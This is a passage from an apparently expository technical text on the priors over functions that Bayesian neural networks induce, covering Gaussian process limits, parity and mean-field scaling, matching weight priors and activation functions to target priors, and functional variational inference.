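The effect of σ_w comes from how differences between inputs pass through the layers. Suppose the weights into a unit have standard deviation σ_w divided by the square root of the number of incoming connections. In a wide layer, a small difference between two inputs is then multiplied by about σ_w times the typical slope of the activation function. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so the difference shrinks at every layer when σ_w is below 1. When σ_w is large enough, small differences grow from layer to layer.

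In the shrinking case, called the ordered regime, a deep network with biases gives almost the same output for every input. This would produce the flattening that Tran and colleagues saw in their random functions as depth increased. In the chaotic regime, two inputs that differ by a single bit can have nearly unrelated outputs. The random function then looks like noise, and knowing its value at one input does little to help predict its value at nearby inputs.

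In the theory of very wide tanh networks without biases, the boundary of the chaotic regime is at σ_w = 1. Another reviewer in the *Peer Review File* asked where the transition occurred in the seven-bit experiments and whether anything special happened there, and requested tests at smaller σ_w. The published article reports broadly the same behaviour for values far below 1. Mingard and colleagues leave open how quickly the bias towards simplicity fades as a network moves into the chaotic regime.

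### The Gaussian process limit

For very wide networks, theory can replace much of the sampling. Radford Neal derived the Gaussian process limit for one hidden layer in 1994. Write the output of a network with N hidden units as

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ φ(uᵢ(x))

where uᵢ(x) is the weighted input to unit i, φ is the activation function and the aᵢ are output weights with mean 0 and variance 1. Choose any finite set of inputs. Each hidden unit contributes a list of numbers, one per input, and the lists from different units are independent and have the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, their scaled sum approaches a joint Gaussian, so the network approaches a Gaussian process with kernel

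k(x, x′) = E[φ(u(x)) φ(u(x′))]

The average is over random settings of one unit's incoming weights. In a deeper network, the same argument applies layer by layer. When a layer is very wide, the average of φ(u(x))φ(u(x′)) over its units is almost the same for every draw of the weights, so the inputs to the next layer are Gaussian with that average as their covariance, plus a constant if the units have biases.

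A designer can therefore compute the kernel by repeating one calculation per layer, or estimate it by averaging f(x)f(x′) over random draws of f. In the ordered regime, the correlation between the outputs at any two inputs approaches 1 as depth grows. In the chaotic regime, Mingard and colleagues show that this correlation goes to 0 for different inputs when depth and σ_w both go to infinity. The outputs at m different inputs are then independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so each of the 2^m possible labellings has probability 2^(−m), as under the uniform prior that gave OR and XOR equal probability.

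A serious drawback of the Gaussian process limit is that the hidden units learn no new features, which theorists call lazy learning. Each hidden unit contributes only about 1/√N to the output, so the network can fit the data with tiny changes to every unit. In the limit, the kernel stays exactly as it was before any data arrived.

### Parity and fixed kernels

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) uses parity functions to show how much this matters. It cites earlier proofs that fixed kernels need more than polynomially many examples to learn these functions, a result that a counting argument explains.

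Each of d input bits is +1 or −1. The parity of a subset of the bits is the product of the bits in it. The parities of any two different subsets are orthogonal functions, meaning that their product averages to zero over all 2^d inputs. Let M be the number of subsets of size k.

After n examples, the mean prediction of a Gaussian process is always a weighted sum of n functions, k(x₁, x), …, k(x_n, x), where x₁ to x_n are the training inputs. The labels affect only the n coefficients in this sum, so all possible predictions lie in a space of at most n dimensions. Each parity has an average square of 1. If one adds up, over all M parities, the part of that square which lies inside the space, the total cannot exceed n because the parities are orthogonal. An average parity therefore has at most n/M of its square inside the space, and the mean squared error is at least

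1 − n/M

In a fully connected network with identically distributed first-layer weights, the kernel treats all input positions alike, so the parities of all subsets of size k are equally hard to learn, on average over random training sets. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. To halve that error, the learner needs at least 92,378 examples for parities of 10 out of 20 bits, and at least about 5 × 10²⁸ for 50 out of 100 bits. As d grows, M grows only polynomially if k is fixed, but exponentially if k is half of d.

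The data contain enough information to identify the parity. A learner that gave equal prior probability to each of the 2^d parities, and none to any other function, would need only slightly more than d examples, because each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong parities. Parities also have simple circuits, since the number of gates needed for XOR grows only linearly with the number of bits. A designer who wants a circuit prior therefore can't get it from a very wide network with standard scaling, however carefully they tune the kernel.

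### Mean-field scaling and reduced entropy

One alternative is to change how the output depends on width. Vaintrob and Hänni study the mean-field scaling, in which the output is an average over hidden units:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ φ(uᵢ(x))

Mean-field scaling still draws all weights from Gaussians, but replaces 1/√N with 1/N. Suppose every hidden unit always outputs 1 and the target output is also 1. With standard scaling, the output Σaᵢ/√N has variance 1, so a value near 1 is common. Conditioning on it moves the mean of each aᵢ by only 1/√N, or 0.01 when N is 10,000. With mean-field scaling, the output is the average of the aᵢ and has standard deviation 1/√N, so the prior probability of a value near 1 falls roughly as e^(−N/2). Conditioning on such a value moves the mean of each aᵢ by about 1, so fitting the data has to change what a typical unit does.

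The toy network spends about half a nat of prior probability per unit. Reduced entropy extends this idea to any target function y:

s(y, ε) = lim sup −(1/N) log P(L ≤ ε), as N → ∞

L is the mean squared error over all 2^d inputs, P is the probability under the weight prior, and ε is the error tolerance. The lim sup (limit superior) is the largest value that the expression keeps coming arbitrarily close to as N grows. Every function has a finite reduced entropy because a large enough network can store its whole truth table, but for most functions this entropy is enormous.

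Głuch and Urbanke (2023), in *Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting*, had earlier measured a function's complexity by the negative log of the prior probability of landing near it. For a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, they found that this complexity grows as log(1/ε) times the number of points where the target function changes slope. Here ε is the root-mean-square error allowed. For a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, log(1/ε) is instead multiplied by the number of basis functions, whether the target is flat or highly variable, so such a linear model has no comparable preference for simple functions. Vaintrob and Hänni divide the complexity by the network's width so that the measure still makes sense for infinitely wide networks.

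Their main theorem concerns a family of target functions, one for each input length d, and networks of a fixed depth. The following conditions are equivalent:

- An infinitely wide Bayesian network learns the targets from a number of examples polynomial in d.
- A Bayesian network of polynomial width learns them from polynomially many examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes them with an error that goes to zero.
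- Their reduced entropy is polynomial in d.

Parity meets the third condition. A network can compute it with d hidden units, where unit j switches on when at least j of the input bits are 1. Adding the units' outputs with alternating signs (+1, −1, +1 and so on) gives 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even. A comment under *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a short post about the result, confirms that Bayesian learning can handle XOR of 1,000 bits, though another notes that gradient descent can't.

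### Compression and cloning

The proof requires converting low reduced entropy into a small network, and a small network back into low reduced entropy. Vaintrob and Hänni call the first step compression. They represent each hidden unit by its values on all 2^d inputs and find the directions in which units vary most. The variances along these directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/λ directions can have a variance of λ or above. The data may have changed the units substantially along these few "active" directions, while the units behave almost as they did under the prior along the many remaining "lazy" ones.

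They sample polynomially many units from the infinite network, keep the active part of each and replace the lazy part with fresh random noise from the prior. For a calculation that uses a unit's values at p inputs and changes no faster than those values, the replacement shifts the expected result by at most p√λ·c. Here c measures how strongly the training loss acts along the lazy directions, and they prove that it is at most polynomial. If λ is small enough, the new network's output is close to the infinite network's at every input, so its error is nearly the same.

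Cloning gives an upper bound on the reduced entropy. It starts with an accurate network that has W units in each hidden layer, and divides each hidden layer of a much wider network into W groups, with each group copying one of the original units. In a network with one hidden layer, this means holding the weights of every unit close to those of its original. With more layers, only the average weight from each group in the layer below needs to be fixed. The other weight directions can stay random, because units within a group give almost the same output and the random contributions cancel. Each unit therefore needs only about d + W + 1 constraints. Holding each one within a distance ρ adds roughly log(1/ρ) nats, plus a term for the size of the weights. The total per unit does not grow with N, so the reduced entropy is at most polynomial in W and d.

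Compression also explains why the network generalises. Each learned function is close to some network in a fixed collection of small networks, and polynomially many examples are enough for training error to be close to true error for every network in that collection.

### Conditions on the theorem

Vaintrob and Hänni assume uniformly drawn Boolean inputs and a bounded activation function, which excludes the widely used ReLU. The exponents in their polynomials grow with depth. They rely on earlier work for the existence of the infinite-width limit. They do not claim that any practical training method finds the posterior, or that the constants are small enough to be useful.

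They also depart from standard Bayesian learning by weighting each parameter setting by exp(−N·β·training loss), where β doesn't depend on the width N. This amounts to assuming Gaussian label noise with variance proportional to 1/N. Without the factor N, a fixed dataset could not outweigh a penalty from the prior that grows with N, and a very wide network's output would stay near zero whatever the labels were. A designer who changes the output scaling therefore has to change the likelihood as well.

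Vaintrob and Hänni offer the claim that a wide network has a circuit prior only as motivation, not as a consequence of the theorem, because their constructions track polynomial size but not depth. The theorem separates functions that are feasible to learn from those that are not, while a target prior has to assign probabilities within the feasible group. A polynomial bound can't determine, for example, whether OR should be eight times as probable as XOR.

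### Comparing networks with programs

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) tries to connect Bayesian learning on networks with Solomonoff induction. He starts with a computable version of the induction that gives every T-bit program equal prior probability and stops each one after a fixed number of steps. Equal probabilities for programs still favour simple functions. A function that needs only 100 bits leaves the other T − 100 free, so about a fraction 2^(−100) of all programs compute it. As with the capped priors mentioned earlier, this learner's total error exceeds that of any program in the set by at most the length, in bits, of that program's shortest version.

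For a network, Bushnaq replaces the count of programs with a volume of weights. The prior is uniform over a box in weight space, the labels are 0 or 1, and the network outputs probabilities. Pick any setting w\* in the box. Let C(w\*, ε) be −log₂ of the fraction of the box in which the network's log-probabilities, in bits, stay within ε of those of w\* on every possible input. After n examples, the total expected error in bits satisfies

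error of the Bayesian network ≤ error of w\* + C(w\*, ε) + nε

The proof needs only one step besides Bayes' rule. The Bayesian prediction averages over all the weights in the box, so dropping the terms for weights that are not close to w\* can only lower the probability it gives to the observed labels. If the weights close to w\* fill a fraction 2^(−1000) of the box and ε is 0.01, then over 10,000 examples the Bayesian network's total log loss exceeds that of w\* by at most 1,100 bits, or 0.11 bits per example.

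Bushnaq assumes exact Bayesian updating and a uniform prior, though he notes that the argument also works for other priors, such as Gaussians. He makes no assumption about how the inputs arise, so the bound still holds if a classifier trained on outdoor photographs starts to receive indoor ones. But all the errors that the bound permits could fall on the first indoor photographs. Like the bound for universal priors, this one also does not cover photographs that nobody ever labels.

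The link to programs remains unproved. Bushnaq conjectures that induction over programs can match a network, with a penalty for describing the architecture, and that a network can match induction over programs, with a penalty for simulating a computer in its weights. He expects something like the first to hold but thinks the second is false in general, because even a family of polynomials would count as a network under his definition. He had hoped that the ability to simulate a time-limited computer, which transformers that write out intermediate steps have, would be enough for the second to hold, but the proof was harder than he expected.

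A long comment on his earlier sketch, *Proof idea*, explains part of the difficulty. In Solomonoff induction, program length affects the error because someone chose a prior that depends on it. With continuous weights, the leading term of the error grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, at a rate that depends on the shape of the weight space around the solution. Showing that a network can run any short program therefore doesn't show that its prior favours short programs. The bound with C(w\*, ε) avoids this objection by using the volume directly, but nobody yet has a good way to estimate that volume for a large network.

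### What a designer can adjust

The initial variance has a strong effect with some activation functions and almost none with others. Mingard and colleagues found that the bias towards simplicity barely changed with σ_w in ReLU networks. This is largely because multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant, so in a network without biases, making every weight ten times larger never changes the sign of the output. A tanh unit flattens out for large inputs, so σ_w matters there. In networks with biases, the ratio of their variance to that of the other weights also matters, as it did for the threshold unit.

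The effect of depth depends on these choices. Extra layers push an ordered tanh network towards constant functions and a chaotic one towards noise. The preprint by Mingard and colleagues cites a proof that adding layers to an infinitely wide ReLU network strengthens its bias towards functions that give the same output on most inputs. Raising σ_w in a tanh network reliably weakens the preference for simplicity, but Mingard and colleagues could not strengthen it much beyond its usual level.

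Width scaling determines whether the hidden units can adapt to the data. With standard scaling, a very wide network keeps a fixed kernel, which is convenient if the target is a Gaussian process. Mean-field scaling suits a target that favours small circuits. The architecture may matter too. *Proof idea* suggests that the prior of a plain feedforward network is related to circuit size, while that of a recurrent network, which applies the same weights many times, is closer to program length.

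These settings are few and coarse. After changing one, a designer can draw new weights and measure the prior again, but no combination of depth and variance is likely to reproduce a detailed target. A closer match requires adjusting many parameters of the weight distribution, or the activation function, to fit the target.

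## Setting weight distributions and activation functions to match a target prior

A designer can use an optimiser to search for the weight prior whose induced prior over functions is closest to the target. Tran and colleagues draw random functions from a target Gaussian process and from an untrained network, estimate the distance between the two distributions, and change the variances of the network's weights to reduce it. This search uses no labels. They then fix the weight prior and carry out ordinary Bayesian inference.

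The distance has to be computed from samples alone because, as *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) notes, one can sample from a network's induced prior but cannot evaluate its density. This makes the KL divergence hard to use, since KL(network ‖ target) contains the entropy of the network's functions, which is difficult to estimate in many dimensions. When Tran and colleagues tried two existing approximations, the match improved for a few iterations and then deteriorated. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

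### Wasserstein matching

Let ψ stand for the adjustable settings of the weight prior, such as one variance for the weights and one for the biases of each layer. Let f_M be the list of a function's values at M measurement inputs, drawn from a distribution q. The objective is

min over ψ, max over θ: E_q [ E_target φ_θ(f_M) − E_network φ_θ(f_M) ]

Here φ_θ is a second network that turns the M values into one number. Its output may not change by more than its input does. Under that constraint, the largest possible gap between the two averages equals the 1-Wasserstein distance. The algorithm repeats three steps:

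1. Draw a fresh set of measurement inputs.
2. Train φ_θ for 200 steps to widen the gap, drawing new functions from both priors at each step.
3. Hold φ_θ fixed and change ψ by one step to narrow the gap.

To get a gradient for a standard deviation σ, they write each weight as σε, with ε drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. In the regression experiments, each measurement set had 100 inputs, 70% from the training data and the rest spread uniformly over the input range. The computation needed to draw from a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of inputs in the set, but does not depend directly on the size of the dataset.

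Suppose that at one input the network's output is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while the target is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two one-dimensional Gaussians is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations, which here is 1. (The 1-Wasserstein distance is 0.80.) Halving the standard deviation of the output weights, and of the output bias if there is one, reduces both distances to 0.

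But the correlations between function values at different inputs may still be wrong. Suppose both priors now have standard deviation 1 at each of two inputs, but the correlation is 0.9 under the network and 0.5 under the target. The priors match at each input separately, but the squared distance between their joint distributions is 0.176. Rescaling the output weights leaves the correlation at 0.9, so the best rescaling lowers the distance only to 0.173. A larger improvement requires changing the hidden layer, for instance by increasing the incoming weights so that the units change faster between the two inputs.

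### What the matched priors gained

Tran and colleagues tried three kinds of weight prior. The simplest is a Gaussian with one variance per layer. A hierarchical version draws each layer's variance at random before drawing the weights. The most flexible passes Gaussian weights through a trainable invertible function, called a normalising flow. Most of their target priors were also hierarchical, with a random amplitude and lengthscale, to avoid fixing a single lengthscale.

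For inference they used stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through weight space with momentum and added noise so as to visit settings roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. They compared test accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs for three image networks:

| Network | Fixed Gaussian | Matched Gaussian | Fixed hierarchical | Matched hierarchical | Five ordinary networks averaged |
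|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 74.65% | 75.15% | 75.22% | 76.51% | 71.13% |
| PreResNet20 | 85.34% | 86.86% | 87.26% | 88.20% | 87.77% |
| VGG16 | 81.47% | 83.34% | 86.03% | 87.03% | 81.96% |

Matching added between 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points. But on VGG16, replacing the fixed Gaussian prior with the fixed hierarchical prior added 4.6 points without any matching. On PreResNet20, sharpening the posterior of the fixed Gaussian prior gave 87.70%, more than the matched Gaussian prior did. The default prior was clearly poor, but these results don't show that a Gaussian process is the right replacement.

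Under the default prior, which gives weights mean 0 and variance 1, a random LeNet5 puts almost every image of a handwritten digit in the same class. After matching, a typical random network spreads the images much more evenly across the classes. In an active learning test, where the model chooses which examples to have labelled, the matched Gaussian prior ended with lower error than the fixed one on six of eight regression datasets, tied on one and did worse on one.

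Tran and colleagues also tested how much better a search using labels would do. For a network with one hidden layer, they tried nine values for each of four variances, or 6,561 combinations. The search took over a day on 512 processor cores and found marginally better settings, whereas their own method runs on a four-core laptop. When they looked only for the weights with the highest posterior density, instead of sampling from the posterior, it was unclear which prior was better for the image networks.

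*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) applies this kind of matching to estimating a simulator's parameters from its output. On one benchmark, the average prediction under the tuned prior was almost perfectly calibrated before the network was fitted to any data. Ordinary Gaussian priors were not calibrated at any of the standard deviations tried.

### Why tuning the variances may not be enough

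In the kernel of a network with one wide hidden layer, the variance of the output weights multiplies the average of φ(u(x))φ(u(x′)), where φ is the activation function and u is the input to a hidden unit. The variance of the output bias is added to this product. The average itself depends on the variances of the incoming weights and the hidden biases. A designer who tunes only variances therefore has four numbers to fit a whole function of x and x′.

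An RBF kernel gives the output the same variance everywhere. If the network uses ReLU units without biases, its output variance is proportional to x², so it is four times as large at x = 2 as at x = 1, whatever the weight variances. Tanh units avoid this growth but flatten out. If all four variances are 1, nearly every unit outputs almost the same value at x = 50 as at x = 100, close to either −1 or 1, so the network's outputs at these two inputs are almost perfectly correlated. Under an RBF kernel with lengthscale 1, they would be virtually independent. Changing the variances moves the points where the units flatten but does not stop them from flattening.

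Adding layers makes the prior more flexible because it adds variances, and normalising flows are more flexible still. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024), in *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes*, object to both approaches. Posterior inference is harder in deep networks. A flow gives each weight its own distribution, so the hidden units are no longer interchangeable and the usual argument for a Gaussian process limit fails. In their one-dimensional test, flow priors with more than two hidden layers predicted worse in the gap between data points.

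### Learning the activation function

Sendera and colleagues keep one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights, but train the activation function along with the variances. The activation function is usually a small network with one input, one output and five hidden units. Every unit in the main network uses the same learned function, so the Gaussian process limit still holds.

They also replace the inner training loop with a formula. For two Gaussian distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is

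‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½]

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. They estimate the means and covariances from 512 or 1,024 sampled functions. The formula is exact for Gaussian distributions, and so only approximate for a network of finite width.

For a target with a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions than the RBF kernel, learning only the activation function gave poor fits. Learning it together with the variances gave much better fits than learning the variances alone. In a one-dimensional regression problem with an RBF target, the shallow network's prior had a 2-Wasserstein distance to the target of 7.06, compared with 7.77 for the best of Tran and colleagues' three priors on a deeper network. The shallow network also had a lower root-mean-square test error, at 0.20 compared with about 0.25. But its negative log-likelihood, which penalises giving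 the true outcome a low probability, was worse, at 0.30 compared with about 0.25.

On standard regression datasets, the shallow network performed about as well as the deeper one. Its error was 2.86 on Boston house prices, compared with 2.84 for the deeper network, and 4.91 on concrete strength, compared with 4.46. On protein data, its error was slightly lower. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. Learned activation functions simplified the network but did not consistently improve accuracy, and they made each matching step about four times slower.

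The simpler network helps on large datasets. On about two million records of household electricity use, matching the prior took an hour and approximate inference took two hours on one graphics processor. Exact Gaussian process inference can take over three days on the same hardware. The network's error was 0.0549, compared with 0.0566 for a standard Gaussian process approximation and a published 0.055 for the exact method. Weakening the prior's influence lowered the error to 0.0537. Sendera and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian process may not have been the best prior for these data.

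Their method can also keep the lengthscale adjustable. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs another network's parameters, takes a lengthscale and returns suitable variances and an activation function. When they chose the lengthscale by maximising the marginal likelihood, they got 1.65 for the network and 1.84 for the Gaussian process.

### Periodic activation functions

A network prior that matches the target on one range of inputs may not match it elsewhere. Sendera and colleagues matched networks to the target on inputs between −3 and 3, and those with an ordinary learned activation function diverged from it outside that range. Networks with activation functions made of sines and cosines still matched the target when the range shifted.

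A case that can be solved by hand shows why. Let φ(u) = cos u + sin u, with u(x) = wx + b, where w and b have independent Gaussian distributions with mean 0. Multiplying out gives

φ(u)φ(u′) = cos(u − u′) + sin(u + u′)

The sine term averages to zero because positive and negative values of w and b are equally likely. The bias cancels in u − u′, leaving cos(w(x − x′)), which depends only on the distance between the inputs. If w has variance 2/l², its average is exp(−(x − x′)²/l²), exactly the RBF kernel with amplitude 1. A wide network with this activation function therefore matches the target at every input without optimisation. Sendera and colleagues train the frequencies and amplitudes of several sines and cosines, which lets them approximate other kernels.

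### Designing an activation function for a chosen kernel

Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2021), in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, derive a general recipe for a wide network with one hidden layer and no biases. It requires all inputs to have the same length, so a kernel depends only on the cosine c of the angle between two inputs. They consider kernels of the form

K(c) = a₀ + a₁c + a₂c² + …

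where no coefficient is negative and the sum of the coefficients is finite.

The recipe builds the activation function from Hermite polynomials, h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2 and so on. If z and z′ are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation c, the average of h_j(z)h_k(z′) is c^k when j = k and 0 otherwise. With the activation function φ = Σ b_k h_k, the induced prior therefore has the kernel Σ b_k²c^k. Setting b_k = √a_k gives the target kernel, Σ a_k c^k.

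Simon and colleagues focus mainly on the tangent kernel, which measures how far a small training step on one input moves the output at another. It is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the two inputs. At infinite width, the tangent kernel governs gradient descent, whereas the kernel of the induced prior governs Bayesian inference. For the same activation function, the tangent kernel is Σ (1 + k)b_k²c^k, so setting b_k = √(a_k/(1 + k)) gives the target kernel Σ a_kc^k.

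Matching the induced prior's kernel to the target K(c) = (c + c²)/2 requires b₁ = b₂ = 0.71. The tangent kernel of that network is c + 1.5c², which gives the squared term too much weight. Matching the tangent kernel to the target instead requires b₁ = 0.50 and b₂ = 0.41. A designer therefore has to decide how to train the network before choosing its activation function.

Simon and colleagues' hardest test was the parity of 11 bits, with half of the 2,048 inputs used for training. The earlier lower bound on the error of fixed kernels does not rule out success here, because only one subset contains all 11 bits. A ReLU network with four hidden layers got 29% of the test inputs right, worse than guessing. They instead looked for a kernel whose value falls quickly as inputs become less similar and changes sign when every bit of one input flips. They expected 75% accuracy, because such a kernel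 can give the right answer for inputs directly opposite a training example but does no better than chance on the rest.

A single hidden layer with the activation function 10 sin(6z) reached 82%, and one with ½ sin(6z) reached 100%. The two tangent kernels differ only by a constant factor, so kernel theory does not explain the perfect score. Simon and colleagues do not explain it either, and they acknowledge choosing these constants after some experimentation. The kernel was useful for designing the network, but the finite network did not behave exactly like kernel regression.

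### The ridgelet prior

Another way to match a kernel is to keep a standard activation function and make the output weights depend on one another. Matsubara, Oates and Briol (2020), in *The Ridgelet Prior*, begin by drawing the hidden layer's weights and biases from independent Gaussians. The ridgelet transform, a tool from harmonic analysis, then gives output weights that make this hidden layer approximate any given smooth function f:

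a = Ψf

Here a is the list of output weights and f is the list of the function's values on a grid. Each entry of the matrix Ψ is calculated from one hidden unit and one grid point, using a known companion function of the activation function. If f comes from a Gaussian process with mean 0 and covariance matrix K on the grid, a is Gaussian with covariance ΨKΨᵀ. The designer can therefore calculate the weight prior without an optimiser.

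Matsubara and colleagues prove an error bound for networks of finite width. One term of the bound shrinks as 1/√N for N hidden units, and another as D^(−1/d) for D grid points and d input dimensions. Halving the second term with ten inputs therefore takes 1,024 times as many grid points. In one dimension, 3,000 hidden units were enough to make sample functions almost indistinguishable from the target's. Evaluating the prior's density takes time proportional to the cube of the layer's width. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (2025) proposes an alternative for which computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

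The ridgelet prior can express structure that independent weights do not. In what they call a proof of concept, Matsubara and colleagues used 43 months of carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii to predict up to 23 months ahead. Their target was a Gaussian process that combined a rising trend with a seasonal cycle. A network with 500 units gave forecasts closer to the target's with the ridgelet prior than with independent weights.

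### Fitting weights to sampled functions

A designer can also draw functions from the target, fit a network to each one and study the resulting weights. Flam-Shepherd, Requeima and Duvenaud (2018), in *Characterizing and Warping the Function space of Bayesian Neural Networks*, speed this up with a hypernetwork h, which receives a function's values f at inputs X and returns weights w = h(f, X). They train it to minimise the average of

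‖f − f̂(X, w)‖²

where f̂ is the output of the network with those weights. Their weight prior is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with the mean and variance observed across many sampled functions.

This recovered the correct weight prior for straight lines, where they already knew it. The method does not need a Gaussian process. They also used random functions of the form a|x + b| + c, and the resulting prior produced functions with similar properties. But the fitted weights were often skewed or heavy-tailed, and neighbouring weights were correlated, which independent Gaussians cannot represent. The hypernetwork also has to output every weight of the main network, which limits the method to fairly small networks. With the approximate inference they used, the desired properties carried over poorly to the posterior.

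In *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling*, Ghorbanian, Casaprima and Olivier (2024) tested which of the discarded properties matter most. For each of four targets, they fitted 100 networks with 7,801 parameters each to sampled functions, starting from nearly identical weights to make the results comparable. They then drew new weights from simpler distributions. Independent Gaussians recovered the average trend, but failed on a target whose uncertainty varied across the input range. Heavier tails did not help. A joint Gaussian that kept the correlations between weights recovered the varying uncertainty, though imperfectly.

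They use these fitted networks as anchors. Network k starts as a fit to one function from the target prior, with weights w_k. It then trains on the real data, with fresh noise added to the labels, and minimises

error on the data + (w − w_k)ᵀ Σ⁺ (w − w_k)

where Σ⁺ is a generalised inverse of the covariance matrix of the fitted weights. The spread of the trained networks' predictions serves as the measure of uncertainty.

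This gives the exact posterior in simple linear cases. Suppose the function is a constant w with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and the only observation is 2, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each ensemble member then minimises (ỹ − w)² + (w − w_k)², where ỹ is the observation plus new noise and w_k is a draw from the prior. The solution is the average of ỹ and w_k. Across many members it has mean 1 and variance 1/2, which matches the exact posterior. For deep networks the method is an approximation.

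Ghorbanian and colleagues tested the method by predicting the stiffness and other properties of a fibre composite from four inputs. With 50 training examples from a different distribution than the test examples, anchoring lowered the error from an ordinary ensemble's 0.24 to 0.16, and a measure of miscalibration from 0.17 to 0.09. But they had fitted the prior's average trend to the labelled training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of prior knowledge. Also, a hundred fitted networks vary in at most 99 independent directions, and with the generalised inverse, the penalty is zero for moving the weights in any of the other 7,702.

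*Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) trains a network to reproduce functions from the reference process and then freezes it, which avoids a prior on the fitted weights. A second, trainable network adds a correction, and a penalty on its weights controls how far their sum can depart from the frozen function.

### Targets and inputs that matching misses

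Most of these methods are designed to match Gaussian processes, the usual limit of wide networks. Random weight variances can produce heavier tails, which make extreme values more likely. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) cites a proof that placing a suitable distribution on the variances of the last layer and the noise gives a Student-t process.

The closed-form distance compares only means and covariances. For example, a target that contains two functions, the constants 1 and −1, with equal probability has the same mean and covariance at every set of inputs as a Gaussian process of random constants with mean 0 and variance 1. The formula gives a distance of zero, although the Gaussian process usually produces constants that have zero probability under the target. The sample-based distance of Tran and colleagues can detect the difference and works with any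 target that can be sampled. But a designer who wants functions computed by small circuits to be probable would still need a weight prior flexible enough to produce them, and the successes so far are mostly with smooth or periodic targets.

The choice of measurement inputs is part of the prior. For CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues compared functions on 32 training images at a time. This does little to constrain the network's behaviour on images unlike those in the training set, where a designer may most want the prior to determine predictions. If every husky in the measurement set stands on snow, the match doesn't constrain how the network treats huskies on grass. Matching needs no labels, so the designer can add photographs of huskies on grass, but only after thinking of that case.

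## Putting the prior into the training objective

Tuning the weight prior before training is limited by how closely a distribution over weights can approximate the target prior over functions. A designer can instead put the target prior into the training objective, so that every training step balances fitting the data against staying close to that prior.

This approach builds on variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. For a network, the family usually gives each weight its own Gaussian, and training adjusts the means and variances. Each draw of the weights yields a function, so these settings also determine a distribution over functions, q. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, train q to maximise

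L(q) = E_q[log p(D | f)] − KL(q ‖ p)

where p is the target prior. The first term rewards functions that fit the data, and the second penalises distance from the target. When the divergence is finite, the objective satisfies

log p(D) − L(q) = KL(q ‖ posterior)

so raising L(q) brings q closer to the exact posterior under the target prior. L(q) can never exceed log p(D), which is why statisticians call it the evidence lower bound.

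In the earlier example of an unknown constant with prior mean 0 and variance 1, observed once as 2 with noise variance 1, a Gaussian q with mean m and variance s² gives, apart from a fixed term,

L = −½[(2 − m)² + s²] − ½[m² + s² − 1 − log s²]

The maximum is at m = 1 and s² = ½, which is the exact posterior.

### Measurement inputs

A function of a continuous input has infinitely many values, so the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is hard to compute. Sun and colleagues prove that it equals the least upper bound of the divergences at finite sets of inputs:

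KL(q ‖ p) = sup over X of KL(q_X ‖ p_X)

Here X is a finite measurement set, and q_X and p_X are the joint distributions of the function's values at the inputs in X. Adding an input to X never lowers the divergence between q_X and p_X.

Nobody can search every finite set. Sun and colleagues first let an adversary pick the inputs with the largest divergence, but the networks generalised poorly. Such inputs tend to lie near the training data, where the posterior differs most from the prior, so nothing pushed the network to follow the prior elsewhere. They settled on random sets, and each training step now works as follows:

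1. Draw a batch of training examples, and add random inputs from the region where predictions will matter.
2. Draw functions from q and evaluate them at all these inputs.
3. Estimate how the fit and the divergence change with the settings of q.
4. Adjust the settings to raise the objective.

The third step needs the gradients of log q_X and log p_X with respect to the function values. Sun and colleagues estimate the network's gradient from samples because, unlike a Gaussian process, a network has no formula for it. The same estimator lets them use targets that can be sampled but have no such formula. With random piecewise constant functions as the target, a tanh network learned sharp jumps, although its posterior samples did not seem to cover all the plausible explanations of the data.

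If X contains every training input, the objective remains a lower bound on log p(D). *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference* (2020) points out that with batches, it bounds only the evidence for the batch. Sun and colleagues accept this and divide the divergence by the batch size instead of the dataset size. On their protein data, with about 36,600 training examples and batches of 500, this multiplies the weight on the divergence by about 73, which is equivalent to counting each example as 1/73 of an example. They argue that the extra weight guards against overfitting, because a finite measurement set underestimates the divergence.

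To test extrapolation, they fitted a network with five hidden layers to 20 noisy points from a sine wave. The target prior was a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel, and the measurement inputs covered a range two and a half times as wide as the data. The network continued the wave almost as the exact Gaussian process did, but with slightly too little uncertainty. Its ReLU units have no built-in periodicity, so the pattern must have come from the prior.

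### Why the divergence can be infinite

Suppose q and p both give independent values at different inputs, with variance 1 under q and variance 4 under p. At one input the divergence is

KL(N(0,1) ‖ N(0,4)) = log 2 + 1/8 − 1/2 ≈ 0.32 nats

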